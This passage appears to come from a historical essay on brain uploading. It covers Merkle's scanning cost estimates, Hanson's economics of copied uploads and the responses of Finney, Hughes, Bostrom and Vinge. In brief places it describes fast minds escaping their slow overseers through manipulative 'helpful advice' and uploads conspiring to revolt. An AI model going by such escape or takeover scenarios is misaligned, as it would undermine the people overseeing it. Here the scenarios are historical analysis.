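| Computing | 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations | $340 billion at late-1980s prices; $34 million twenty years later |

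These items add up to between $700 million and $800 million at the twenty-year price for computing. At the ten-year price, computing alone puts the project well over $1 billion. On Merkle's figures, the total would therefore fall below $1 billion after fifteen or sixteen years, in the later part of his range.

The total doesn't depend much on how fast computing gets cheaper. Moravec had assumed a thousandfold fall in twenty years, a tenth of the drop Merkle assumed, and at that rate the total would still be only a little over a billion dollars. However, the list is nearly all equipment, with no entry for salaries or for writing the software.

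### A scan needs more computing than a brain

The scan would need 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for three years. In his 1989 article on the brain's energy use, Merkle estimated that the brain itself performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, so even the top of his range is less than a tenth of the rate the scan requires.

He had reached that range partly from the energy a nerve impulse uses in each jump along an insulated fibre, which he calculated by treating the fibre as a row of capacitors, or devices that store charge. One bare gap and the insulated stretch next to it have a capacitance of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and the effective voltage is about 0.11 volts:

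½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the typical distance between synapses along a signal's path, which textbooks didn't usually give. He estimated it from the fact that a person can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second. A synapse takes about a thousandth of a second to respond, so the signal can pass through at most 100 of them in a row. It probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time, or one millimetre per synapse. This is a rough guess based on a single task.

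If both estimates are about right, a computer that matches the brain becomes affordable before one that can process a brain scan. If computing prices fall a hundredfold per decade, it would arrive six to twenty-one years earlier for the same money. AI researchers could spend those years experimenting with machines as powerful as the brain while those who wanted to scan one waited for cheaper chips.

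A weakness of this comparison is that the two kinds of operation differ. One operation in the scan is a multiplication and an addition on a chip. Modelling what happens at a synapse might take one such step or thousands, and the energy calculation can't show which. If it takes thousands, the hardware to run an upload might arrive no earlier than the hardware for the scan. Designed AI would keep its advantage because it doesn't have to imitate synapses.

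### The program that would trace the fibres

The scan also needed a program that could follow each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and none existed. Researchers traced the outlines by hand, and it had taken them a great deal of tedious work to map the entire nervous system of a roundworm, which has about 300 nerve cells. A system at Columbia University could follow a fibre through several slices if the image was clean and a person supervised. The nearest thing to full automation was a reconstruction of a network of capillaries, which are easier to trace because their hollow centres stand out.

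Merkle thought better stains would help. Biologists had chosen stains for human viewers, who prefer detail, while a computer would do better with plain outlines. Someone in Cyrus Levinthal's laboratory had once accidentally produced such a stain in zebrafish tissue. It turned everything between the cells black and left their insides almost clear, but it wasn't reproducible.

Merkle's proposed first goal was to fully automate the analysis of a cube of brain tissue 100 microns on a side, about a billionth of a human brain. He thought this might take a decade. He believed scaling up from there would be mainly a matter of money, because a small project would have to solve nearly all the software problems of a large one.

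He was probably too optimistic about this, because errors build up along a fibre. Suppose a program loses track of a fibre once in every 10,000 slices. It would correctly trace about 99 in 100 fibres through a cube 100 slices thick. But a fibre running 5 centimetres across the brain passes through 50,000 slices, so the program would lose it about five times. Long fibres are often thicker and easier to follow, which would reduce the problem. Even so, a program that does well on the cube could produce a badly wrong map of the brain.

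Merkle expected that software would eventually trace neurons, mainly because people could already do it by eye. He admitted that he couldn't infer from this whether computers would need "a few years or a few centuries". He had argued in the same way that AI would eventually succeed, and was just as uncertain about when. Anyone who preferred the scan therefore needed some reason to think that tracing neurons is easier than building a mind.

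Merkle had a good argument that a program could analyse the scans. It would need to recognise only 20 or 30 kinds of object inside cells. It would have data on the complete volume, with no changes in lighting or viewpoint to correct for, and AI had generally done best on narrow problems of this kind. Still, the program would itself be AI, so the scanning route could not get far ahead of progress in machine vision.

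### What nanotechnology would add

Merkle left molecular nanotechnology out of the 1989 calculation. He considered it almost certainly feasible, but nobody had demonstrated it, and he wanted to count only on gradual improvements to existing technology. He listed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* among the possible breakthroughs he was setting aside. Someone who thought assemblers were impossible could still accept his case for scanning a brain. Readers could easily miss this because enthusiasts usually discussed uploading and nanotechnology together.

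Merkle returned to nanotechnology in a long article for the magazine *Cryonics* (1994), where he asked whether future doctors could repair a frozen brain. He described the most thorough method he could analyse, though he didn't expect anyone to use it in that form. Machines would crack the frozen brain in half and keep halving the pieces until they were small enough for molecular devices to handle. Mechanical arms in eight sizes, from a metre long down to a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, would pass the pieces along. The molecular devices would take each piece apart and record the type, position and orientation of every large molecule.

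Merkle allowed 100 seconds for each of the brain's 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules and one second for each of its 2 × 10²³ lipids, the fatty molecules in cell membranes. That included time for repairs:

(1.2 × 10²¹ × 100) + (2 × 10²³ × 1) = 3.2 × 10²³ device-seconds

Finishing in about three years would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ devices, but together they would weigh only 5 to 53 grams. A computer would then use the record to work out what the healthy brain had been like, and machines would rebuild it.

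The main advantage of molecular devices over an electron microscope is that they would identify the receptors and channels that determine how a cell responds. Merkle noted that microscopy of thin slices recovers little or no chemical information. Molecular devices would also avoid the buckling and tearing of thin slices. The record would take up about 10²⁵ bits, a thousand times more than the raw image from the scan he described in 1989, but he expected molecular computers to handle that.

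In the article, Merkle presented uploading as an alternative to rebuilding the brain. Once the record existed, engineers could use it to make an "artificial brain". He didn't try to settle whether the person would survive this, but pointed out that it would preserve abilities either way, such as Einstein's knowledge or Steven Spielberg's talent for making profitable films. He thought many people would still prefer to have their bodies back.

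Merkle was in no hurry for this technology, since a frozen patient can wait. *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), a shorter version of the article, refers to medical care in the late 21st or 22nd century. The microscope project, however, was supposed to be feasible by about 2009, so this cruder scan was more relevant to anyone who wanted uploads before designed AI. In *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018), Merkle still separated the two technologies, writing that repairing a brain in place would require nanorobots, while scanning a brain to emulate it "could benefit from" them.

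### From a wiring map to a working brain

Even a perfect scan produces only a description of a brain that has stopped working. Turning that description into an upload requires knowing how each part of the brain behaved when it was alive. Merkle wrote in 1989 that he would treat this question "all too briefly", because a proper discussion would easily double the length of his report.

Merkle listed the information a model would need: where every synapse is and precisely how it behaves electrically, which stretches of membrane can produce an impulse, how strong a signal has to be to trigger one, and how slower chemical signals alter a cell's responses over minutes or hours. The wiring map shows where the synapses are and gives at best some clues to the rest.

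Merkle had evidence that a synapse's appearance is a clue to its function. Most synapses in the cortex look like one of two types, and in every case studied by then, one type excited the next cell and the other inhibited it. In sea snails, a synapse looked different in trained animals, and the difference matched a change in its strength. For information that shape doesn't reveal, he suggested stains made from nerve poisons, some of which bind tightly to one kind of channel or receptor.

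This is encouraging, but it falls well short of a method. Knowing that a synapse excites a neuron gives the direction of the effect, but a model also needs its size and timing. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can behave differently if their membranes contain different mixtures of channels. Merkle acknowledged that many of the molecules involved had no suitable stain yet, and that he hadn't considered the problems of using several stains on the same tissue.

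Molecular scanning would supply much of the missing chemistry, but it would be more useful for cryonics than for uploading. Doctors who put every molecule of a brain back in its place wouldn't need to understand how the brain works, because the molecules would interact as they did before. An upload has no molecules, so someone would have to write rules that reproduce the effects of those interactions.

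Simulating the physics directly might avoid this, but it would take far too much computation. Simulations of moving molecules usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The brain contains about 4 × 10²⁵ water molecules, so simulating one second of brain activity would require 4 × 10⁴⁰ updates for the water alone. In the 1994 article, Merkle allowed 10³⁷ logic operations for the whole repair. Even if each update took only one operation, when it would really take far more, that many operations would simulate only a quarter of a millisecond. Uploading therefore needs simpler models of synapses and cells that still get the behaviour right.

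Finding those models may be much easier than understanding a whole mind. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, but presumably far fewer kinds of synapse, and researchers can study each kind in living animal tissue. Hanson made this modeling a separate stage of his recipe for an upload. Memory may also tolerate some measurement errors. If a lifetime of memory amounts to 10⁹ bits, the brain has about a million synapses for every bit, and small random errors in measuring them could largely cancel out. An error in the model for one kind of synapse would not cancel out, because it would affect every synapse of that kind in the same way.

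Such an error would also be hard to find. Moravec's robot surgeon could compare each piece of the simulation with the living tissue beside it and adjust the program until they matched. Merkle's scan slices up a dead brain, leaving no living tissue to check the model against. If the finished model behaved strangely, its makers would have to work out whether the map was wrong, the rules were wrong, or the person had behaved that way too.

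Merkle could estimate when the hardware would arrive because chip prices had fallen steadily for years. He had no comparable trend for discoveries about how neurons behave, so his estimate of ten to twenty years applies to mapping a brain, not to uploading one. In 1989, for example, biologists already had a diagram of the roundworm's entire nervous system, but nobody had a program that behaved like a worm.

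## Hanson's 1994 case that uploads could come first

Merkle could explain how to map a brain but not how to turn the map into a working mind. *If Uploads Come First* assumed that researchers would some day do this, and asked what would follow if they did it before anyone learned to design an AI. Hanson answered mostly in economic terms, discussing who would pay to create uploads, what the uploads would earn, and what sort of person would end up doing most of the world's work.

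Hanson had tried out the idea on sci.nanotech on the last day of 1990. His post, *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson, 1990), divided the future into three ages. Assemblers would first make nearly everyone richer, uploading would come next, and AI that could compete with human minds would come last. He argued that most people in the uploading age might live on the edge of poverty, admitted that this claim was outrageous, and asked readers where the argument went wrong. His only reason for putting uploads before AI was that nobody has to understand a whole brain to copy it. He wrote the fuller essay over the Christmas break of his first year of graduate school in economics, as he recalled in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes.

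### The premises

The essay's argument is conditional on uploads coming first. Hanson thought this scenario "rather likely" but didn't claim to have shown it, and he noted that his financial advice would serve readers equally well if AI came first.

His first premise is that designing intelligence may be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face. The brain is among the most complex systems we know of, so our understanding of it may grow slowly, and designing something equivalent from scratch may be about as hard. The support for this is a footnote, in which Hanson calls it his impression from nine years of AI research and adds that many AI researchers disagree. A moderator who introduced Hanson at a later talk described those nine years, at Lockheed and NASA, as covering statistics and hypertext publishing as well as AI, so the impression may rest on rather less than nine years of AI.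 Still, it was a less convenient belief for an AI researcher than Moravec's faith in robotics was for a roboticist. (Hanson had just left the field, which made it easier.)

The second premise is that computers as powerful as the brain will arrive well before software as good as the brain's. Hanson noted that a programmer in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could, and he expected programmers to make equally poor use of the first computers as powerful as the brain. He even suspected that existing hardware was good enough for a slow AI that dealt little with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer.

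The third premise is that researchers can model small pieces of brain without understanding the whole. Hanson thought a good enough model of each kind of piece must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brain states survive small disturbances. He thought it extremely unlikely that quantum gravity plays an important part in the brain, as the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested. On scanning, he cited Merkle's 1989 report.

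All this supports the claim that uploading is possible, but the claim that it would come first needs further argument. The slow progress in brain science that makes AI hard might also delay the cell models that uploading requires. Hanson's case depended on scientists understanding single brain cells well before they understood the brain as a whole.

He also needed human labor to stay valuable in the meantime, since otherwise nobody would pay for uploads. In 1990 he had argued that one mind directing a billion dumb digging machines would mine an asteroid less well than a thousand or a million minds directing half as many. By 1994 he had a textbook model. Suppose people's satisfaction is roughly a product of powers of their leisure and their consumption. Someone who lives on wages alone then wants the same share of time off whatever the wage is, which fits the fact that people still work although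 they are far richer than their ancestors. Unearned income changes this:

share of time wanted for leisure = *s* × (1 + unearned income ÷ full-time wage)

Here *s* is the share of their time that a person with no unearned income would want as leisure. Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner. Ignoring upkeep, that is an unearned income of 100 full-time wages, so the owner wants 101 times as much leisure. Anyone who would have wanted even one percent of their time off stops working. Without AI nobody has such an income, so people keep working, and most wealth is still their ability to work.

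At that point there would be cheap, powerful computers, expensive human workers, and a way to run human minds on the computers. Hanson expected investors to notice the opportunity, and he used the word "dawn" for the day they started investing.

Hanson kept to this position for years but stated it more carefully. *Corporate Uploads Take Over* (Hanson 2000) assumes that running an upload becomes cheaper than hiring a human while human labor is still valuable, and well before most people can afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Robert Bradbury, another member of the Extropians list, objected that the first uploads would need a room full of hardware, and that ten or fifteen years might pass before one cost less to run than a person's food. But an employer would compare the cost of an upload with a salary, which is usually much more than a food bill. Bradbury also suggested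 that ever better AI might take the jobs first, and Hanson agreed that this was possible.

### A worker seven millimetres tall

Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory to run at ordinary human speed. It could run much faster on the mechanical nanocomputers that Drexler had designed on paper. A fast mind in a full-sized body would spend most of its time waiting for its arms to move, so Hanson imagined the fast upload with a smaller body.

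The reasoning is in a calculation that Hanson had posted to sci.nanotech in 1992. If a body keeps its shape and materials but shrinks, each movement takes proportionally less time. A person six feet tall measures about 1,830 millimetres:

1,830 millimetres ÷ 7 millimetres ≈ 260

A body 7 millimetres tall should therefore move about 260 times as fast as ours, and its brain has to keep up:

10¹⁵ × 260 = 2.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions per second

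Drexler's processor performed a billion instructions per second in a cube 400 billionths of a metre on a side, so several hundred million would fit in half of the tiny skull, with memory in the other half. Heat was a bigger problem than space. At full speed the processors would give off 56 watts, and the mind would run 2.4 times too fast for its body. Heat falls with the square of the speed, so by the 1992 formulas a mind slowed to match its body would give off about 10 watts. The 1994 essay puts the figure at 16. Hanson thought such a person would glow like Tinkerbell in air and might prefer to live underwater.

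Hanson imagined billions of uploads in one high-rise building, with tiny trees and an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day. He added that they would need enough power and cooling. At 16 watts each, a billion uploads would use 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large power stations.

Hanson's economic argument doesn't depend on any of this. He expected early uploads to gain little from great speed, because people learn most jobs from co-workers, who would still be running at human speed. He expected faster communities to become worthwhile later, once uploads made up more of the economy. He told Bradbury in 2000 that if humans earn a lot, an upload only has to be as good as a human to earn as much.

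### How a few willing workers could set the wage

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having another of herself around, and the copy would have to start without her job, her possessions or her spouse. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to have a life worth living, which depends on whether its pay would cover some minimum standard. If the pay is well above the minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

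The lawyer therefore has a lowest acceptable income, and she keeps agreeing to be copied as long as the going wage is higher. Her copies think as she does and agree too, so they multiply until the wage falls to that income. This would happen even if most uploads found the idea repellent, because a few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs although there are more lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of the same woman.

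An example with invented figures shows how this can make a society richer. Suppose contract law is the only business on an island, where 1,000 human lawyers each earn $50,000 a year. Their offices, libraries and software earn the owners another $50 million a year, so total output is $100 million. Suppose this capital stays fixed, and output grows with the square root of the number of lawyers because each new lawyer has less to work with. Half of all output then goes to wages and half to the owners of capital. This is a simple case of the model in Hanson's footnote, in which output is a product of powers of labor and capital.

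An upload on the island accepts a copy if the copy will earn at least $10,000 a year. Of that, $5,000 repays the loan for its hardware, $2,000 pays for power and upkeep, and $3,000 is for whatever makes life worth living.

| Lawyers (invented figures) | Wage | Total output | Paid in wages | Paid to owners of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all human | $50,000 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
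| 4,000 | $25,000 | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 25,000 | $10,000 | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |

With 4,000 lawyers, a new copy can still earn $15,000 more than it needs, so copying continues until there are 25,000 lawyers. If all the humans are still working, 24,000 of the lawyers are uploads, and their hardware and power cost $168 million. That leaves $332 million, more than three times what the island produced before, although the wage has fallen by four fifths.

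Hanson's own figures were more extreme. In his exchange with Bradbury, he compared a human at $50,000 a year with an upload at $500. On the island, a wage of $500 would mean ten million lawyers, and it would be absurd to assume that they share the same offices.

Hanson acknowledged that early uploads would lack proper bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A thousand copies of one person might also be short of fresh ideas, though their sameness could help them build a reputation in a trade like contract law. If no upload knew a trade, investors would pay to train one and then sell copies at a price that recovered the cost, as software companies do.

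Billy Brown, another list member, objected in 2000 that uploads also buy things, which would raise the demand for labor and support wages. Hanson replied that he got the same result when he included this effect in a formal growth model. That seems right as long as copying is unlimited, because extra demand raises the wage only until enough new copies are made to bring it back to the minimum. Brown also expected each copy to take a team of specialists weeks or months. Hanson answered that the scan would be expensive, but that anyone with a second computer could copy the upload because it is software.

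### Who gains and who loses

On the invented island, the income of a human who owns no capital falls from $50,000 to $10,000, while the income of one who owns a thousandth of the capital rises from $100,000 to $260,000. The human lawyers together lose $40 million in wages and the owners of capital gain $200 million, so a 20% tax on that gain would replace all the lost wages.

Hanson said that an upload transition could make almost everyone better off. He advised readers to spread their savings across mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. A person who did this could stop working and get steadily richer. In a remark quoted in *Racing Toward The Spike*, he added that an upload who limited their copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth". A 2016 Econlib review of his later book *The Age of Em* compared the humans in it to shareholders.

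People with no savings most need the advice to diversify, but they can't follow it. They could try to sell a share of their future wages, but a buyer who accepted Hanson's forecast would offer very little for it. Bradbury asked why people who expected copies to drive them out of the market would accept the copying. Hanson answered that in the simplest models the winners gain more than the losers lose, so transfers could leave everyone better off. He conceded that governments typically don't arrange such transfers.

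It is harder to judge whether uploads themselves would gain. Hanson wrote that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the uploads' point of view, because choosing to copy themselves showed that they preferred many poorer copies to one rich one. Hal Finney, who had commented on drafts of the essay, doubted this. In *Re: Upload Economics*, Finney (2000) pointed out that every new copy lowers the wages of all the others. Uploads might all prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, but each of them might reasonably agree to one or two more copies, and together they would end up in the situation that none of them wanted.

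Hanson replied that this was no net loss to the economy, because employers gain in cheaper labor what the other workers lose in wages. He was confident that some redistribution would leave everyone better off, including uploads. He was right about the total, but Finney was objecting to the essay's inference that uploads like the result because of the choices they make. People caught in a race to the bottom make the same choices even if they dislike the result.

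### Which values copying would favor

Hanson thought the most important effect would be on what people want. Darwinian selection works on values as well as bodies if children inherit their parents' values. People who want large families and can support them leave more descendants, so their values should spread over enough generations. Hanson's example was the Hutterites, an American religious group who had averaged nine children per family for a century. But a human generation takes decades, and the world was changing faster than that.

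Uploads can reproduce as fast as factories can make hardware and lenders can pay for it. A copy needs no childhood or training, and it starts with exactly the original's values, whereas human children pick up ideas from many people. Suppose only one upload in a thousand is willing to copy at the going wage. After ten doublings, those uploads and their copies outnumber the rest. Ten doublings take 250 years at one per 25-year generation, but only ten weeks at one per week.

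As wages fall, the attitudes that spread are those of the uploads who keep copying themselves at the lowest wages, capable people who "value life even when life is hard". Hanson expected them to give up any comfort or leisure that didn't improve their work enough to cover its cost. He thought there would be a limit to their poverty, because a worker too poor to work well can't afford the next copy.

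Attitudes to copying would change too. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of the wealth. Those who made too many copies because they liked the company would be numerous for a while and then run out of money. Selection would favor families that treated copies as investments and made only profitable ones.

A copy might be offered a job that could pay very well but would probably fail, leaving the copy unable to afford its hardware. Most people would refuse because failure would mean the copy's death. Hanson also expected selection to favor those who saw such a death as not much worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much.

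A family of copies could not be as relaxed about risks that might ruin all of them. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of tripling the family's wealth or wiping it out. The average gain is 50 percent, but a family that staked everything ten times in a row would survive once in 1,024 tries. If a thousand copies each took the gamble separately with their own money, about half would die and the family would be about 50 percent richer. In a footnote, Hanson explains this using utility, economists' measure of how much someone values an outcome. In the long run, utility should rise in proportion to wealth, but over short, independent periods it should rise only with the logarithm of the return, which makes total loss infinitely bad.

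Hanson thought the desire for children would be the hardest value to change. Raising children would also be expensive, because it takes years, while a trained adult could be copied in moments.

Lenders would speed up this selection, because they could look for suitable people in advance instead of waiting for unsuitable ones to fail. In a July 2000 message to the list, Hanson asked whom you would choose if you had a billion dollars to spend on uploading one person and hoped to sell billions of copies. He suggested someone smart, tough and above all "meek", who would do the job without drawing attention, accept a modest life, and not mind being turned off when there was no work. The 1994 essay also mentions a nastier method, which is to try drugs or even torture on an upload, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it works. Hanson didn't advocate this and suspected that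 ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

Most of the effect of this selection may therefore come without altering anyone's mind. It first picks a few unusual people from the existing human range and fills the economy with copies of them. After that, values can change only as fast as people change with age or adapt to extreme circumstances, but a fast upload can go through centuries of experience in a year or two. An upload starts with human values because it starts with one person's values, but those are a much weaker guide to the values of a population of billions that lenders and low wages have selected. Moravec, who expected uploads to turn gradually into AIs, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument.

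### Hanson's advice to voters and politicians

Hanson advised governments to let uploads in, tax them if necessary, and avoid holding them back. Voters already upset by foreign competition would probably demand a ban on "machine-people" with strange values. But unless nearly every country agreed, a ban would only move the work elsewhere, and some people would run uploads in secret. He thought a tax was better than a ban, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

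Finney expected people to vote for restrictions, because they already opposed immigration for fear of losing their jobs, and uploads would seem far more threatening. He added that uploads with legal rights would be much less profitable. Hanson agreed that this scenario was plausible and said much depended on how many people had diversified savings and whether other countries would tolerate one that got rich by allowing uploads. In a similar exchange, Peter McCluskey guessed that if animals could suddenly do a third of human work, moral revulsion would lead to laws against animal labor almost everywhere. Hanson asked him to imagine Cuba or North Korea putting such apes to work and starting to boom. He doubted the rest of the world would invade or blockade them to stop it.

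Hanson's more original argument was that delaying uploads would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. Even if politicians stopped work on uploading, computers would keep getting cheaper. When the first uploads arrived, their owners could immediately run them fast and copy them in huge numbers, so copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill nearly every job before anyone else could afford a scan.

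Merkle's figures give this some support. Once computing was cheap, microscopes and other equipment would make up nearly all the cost of his scan, while the price of running a copy would keep falling with the price of chips. A longer wait would therefore give a greater advantage to whoever had already paid for a scan. But the argument leaves out what people could do with the extra time. Hanson himself wanted new financial institutions, new laws on debt and a public used to the idea, all of which would take time.

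He also wanted uploads to live among ordinary people, work with them, and use the same banks. He warned against sending them into space, where Moravec wanted anyone who became a machine to go. Hanson argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

### Poverty, slavery and revolt

Hughes attacked the essay in a 2004 book as a "dismal, elitist utopia". In a 2006 exchange, he called it social Darwinism because it described a world that weeded out anyone who might want a union or a minimum wage. Hanson answered that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest. Hanson had a fair complaint, since the essay does propose a tax, but it proposes one "if forced" by voters, so Hughes had some reason to call the support grudging.

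Hanson and Hughes disagreed most deeply about whether it is good to create more people. Hanson thought that bringing someone into existence with a life worth living is good, so a policy that raised upload wages by preventing most uploads from existing would be hard to justify. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, so limits on copying would make perfect sense. Hanson's view makes low wages look much better, provided that the lives really are worth living. His 1990 description of harsh, alien working conditions and a constant fear that bankruptcy would mean erasure isn't encouraging on that point. The 1994 essay describes much the same poverty, but says it is bearable because selection has favored people who don't mind it.

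Hughes proposed laws to protect uploads, including one that reserved at least 30 percent of their computing time for their own enrichment. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce such laws. If an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100, a man who needs 10,000 employees can pay $1 million, or he can secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies won't report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hughes thought that cheap electronic surveillance might make this possible, and the two agreed that it would take global governance.

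Hanson also asked who would receive the money if governments redistributed it. A family of a million copies that earn $1,000 each could count as a million poor people or as one person with a billion dollars. Hughes first said that "rich to poor" was clear enough, but he later considered this a serious problem and wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

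Slavery is a more damaging objection to the wage model, which assumes that a copy exists because someone with the same mind judged that its life would be worth living. A thief can make copies without that consent. Hanson wrote that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves "in various hidden corners". He expected uploads to become rather paranoid, to avoid travelling as data without strong cryptography, and to rig their skulls to self-destruct if anyone broke in. Giulio Prisco, who commented on the debate with Hughes, imagined slaves chained to virtual chairs that glowed white-hot whenever they slowed down. Prisco wanted laws and something like the copy protection on music, but expected crackers to get around it.

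Slaves would be a problem for free uploads too. On the invented island, a free upload needs $10,000 a year, including $3,000 for the things that make life worth living. A slave's owner can choose not to spend that $3,000 and sell the same work for $7,000.

An upload's owner might not be a criminal. Hanson suggested in 2000 that the first upload could be a cryonics patient, who would be legally dead, and that the company might keep its uploads from talking to the public in human ways. Customers would see useful software and might prefer not to ask how it worked. "It might not be right," he wrote, "but people can be remarkably blind when it suits them." The 1994 essay, however, warns that treating uploads as property would be especially unwise.

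One objection was that uploads might revolt, because they would do most of the work and hand over a large part of their wages to lenders. Hanson replied that short people could get together tonight and kill all the tall people, but they don't, because some of their best friends are tall and because blond people might be next. Any society contains groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but they rarely do.

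This argument works well for short people, who have little in common except their height. A million copies of one person would coordinate far more easily. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and thought others might centralize their decisions to control prices. Speed would also help, because an eight-hour night is nearly three months to someone who thinks 260 times as fast. Uploads could form a conspiracy and finish planning it before the humans woke up. Friendships between humans and uploads would be difficult at that speed, which weakens Hanson's case for peace through integration. His case would be stronger for early uploads, who would run closer to human speed.

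### Bostrom's objection

Hanson's scenario still includes people who find their lives worth living. Bostrom (2004) cited Hanson's essay in *The Future of Human Evolution* and asked whether competition would preserve even such people. He said nobody had good grounds for confidence that it would, though he did not claim that it would fail to.

Human incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Hanson thought this depended on two temporary facts: people reproduce slowly, and most of them don't try to have as many children as they can. Uploads could be copied quickly, and selection would then favor those that made as many copies of themselves as they could. If a government guaranteed uploads an income and let them copy freely, it would quickly go bankrupt.

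In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", uploads still have experiences, but those who spend time on humor, love, art or friendship lose out to those who work without a break. Bostrom imagined endless drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Hanson had predicted something close to this when he wrote that uploads would eliminate frills. He and Bostrom differ over how much this loss matters, and perhaps over how many pleasures would turn out to make uploads better workers.

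In the other scenario, which goes further, uploads begin to buy parts of their thinking, such as arithmetic or verbal skill, from specialized modules that do it better and charge little. Uploads that keep doing everything themselves are less efficient and gradually fall behind. The economy could become enormous, but in the end there may be no complete minds left to enjoy it, only modules trading with one another, and possibly nothing that has any experiences.

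Hanson's forecast stops just short of this. He wrote that the upload era would end when people learned to merge minds or split off parts of them, and that he could not see beyond that point. His defense of low wages also applies only up to that point, since it depends on there being someone to find life worth living.

In Hanson's scenario, humans who aren't copied can own capital and go on enjoying life. He told readers who didn't want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom thought even this would be a disaster, because the hard workers would take up nearly all the resources that others could have used for better lives. He also doubted the arrangement would last. Powerful competitors might rob the owners, openly or by influencing governments. The values of the owners or their descendants might drift. And although a million people might each want such lives to continue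 into the far future, each would be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

Uploads could protect their own values better than humans can. Bostrom suggested that an upload might leave a trusted copy in charge of any change to its mind, with authority to reverse it. But this would not stop other people from choosing differently, and some apparently would. When the SL4 mailing list discussed the essay, one member said that an all-work mind might be among the first things he tried after uploading. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, was appalled and told him not to consider such a change until he understood the basic issues. One volunteer is very little evidence about people in general, but by Hanson's reasoning a few would be enough.

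Bostrom proposed changing the incentives, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing minds that still enjoy things. A single country could not do this for long, because countries without the tax would outgrow it. He concluded that the policy would require a "singleton", his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

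Hanson used the example of a man with 10,000 secret copies to show how hard it would be to raise upload wages much above their natural level, since inspectors would need to reach every computer on Earth. Bostrom was willing to consider an authority with that kind of reach because he thought the alternative might be a world with nobody in it worth protecting. He also warned that such an authority could become oppressive, and that the oppression might be permanent.

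## The 1998 dispute over how fast change would be

Hanson's 1994 essay explained what copying would do to wages but did not estimate how fast the whole economy would grow. The best-known forecast of extreme speed came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, he predicted that technology would produce superhuman minds within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterward. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail at that point. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

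### Vinge's four routes

Vinge saw four ways to create superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people.
- A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single mind.
- The links between computers and people might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge's list does not include uploading, though he probably knew of the idea, since he cited both *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children*. He also thought that intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route than AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Drexler had used a similar argument for copying brains, but Vinge applied it to more modest projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

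Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would also be safer, but he finished the essay unsure. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped humans, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge's argument for rapid change began with evolution. Natural selection is slow because it has to try out each change on living animals. Humans can imagine the results of an action first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to bring another change of that size. Superhuman minds could also create still smarter ones in less time. He thought the world might be unrecognizable a month or two, or perhaps a day or two, after the first one appeared.

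Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", an ordinary mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be a better kind of mind. For the first, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog.

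Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind understates what weak superhumanity, a human-level mind run faster, could achieve. Dogs can't write down what they learn, so a thousand years of dog thought wouldn't add up to much. Humans went from stone tools to computers with roughly the same brains, mostly by building on what earlier people had recorded. A human mind run a million times faster might therefore get a long way without becoming any cleverer.

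### Hanson's two weeks of discussion

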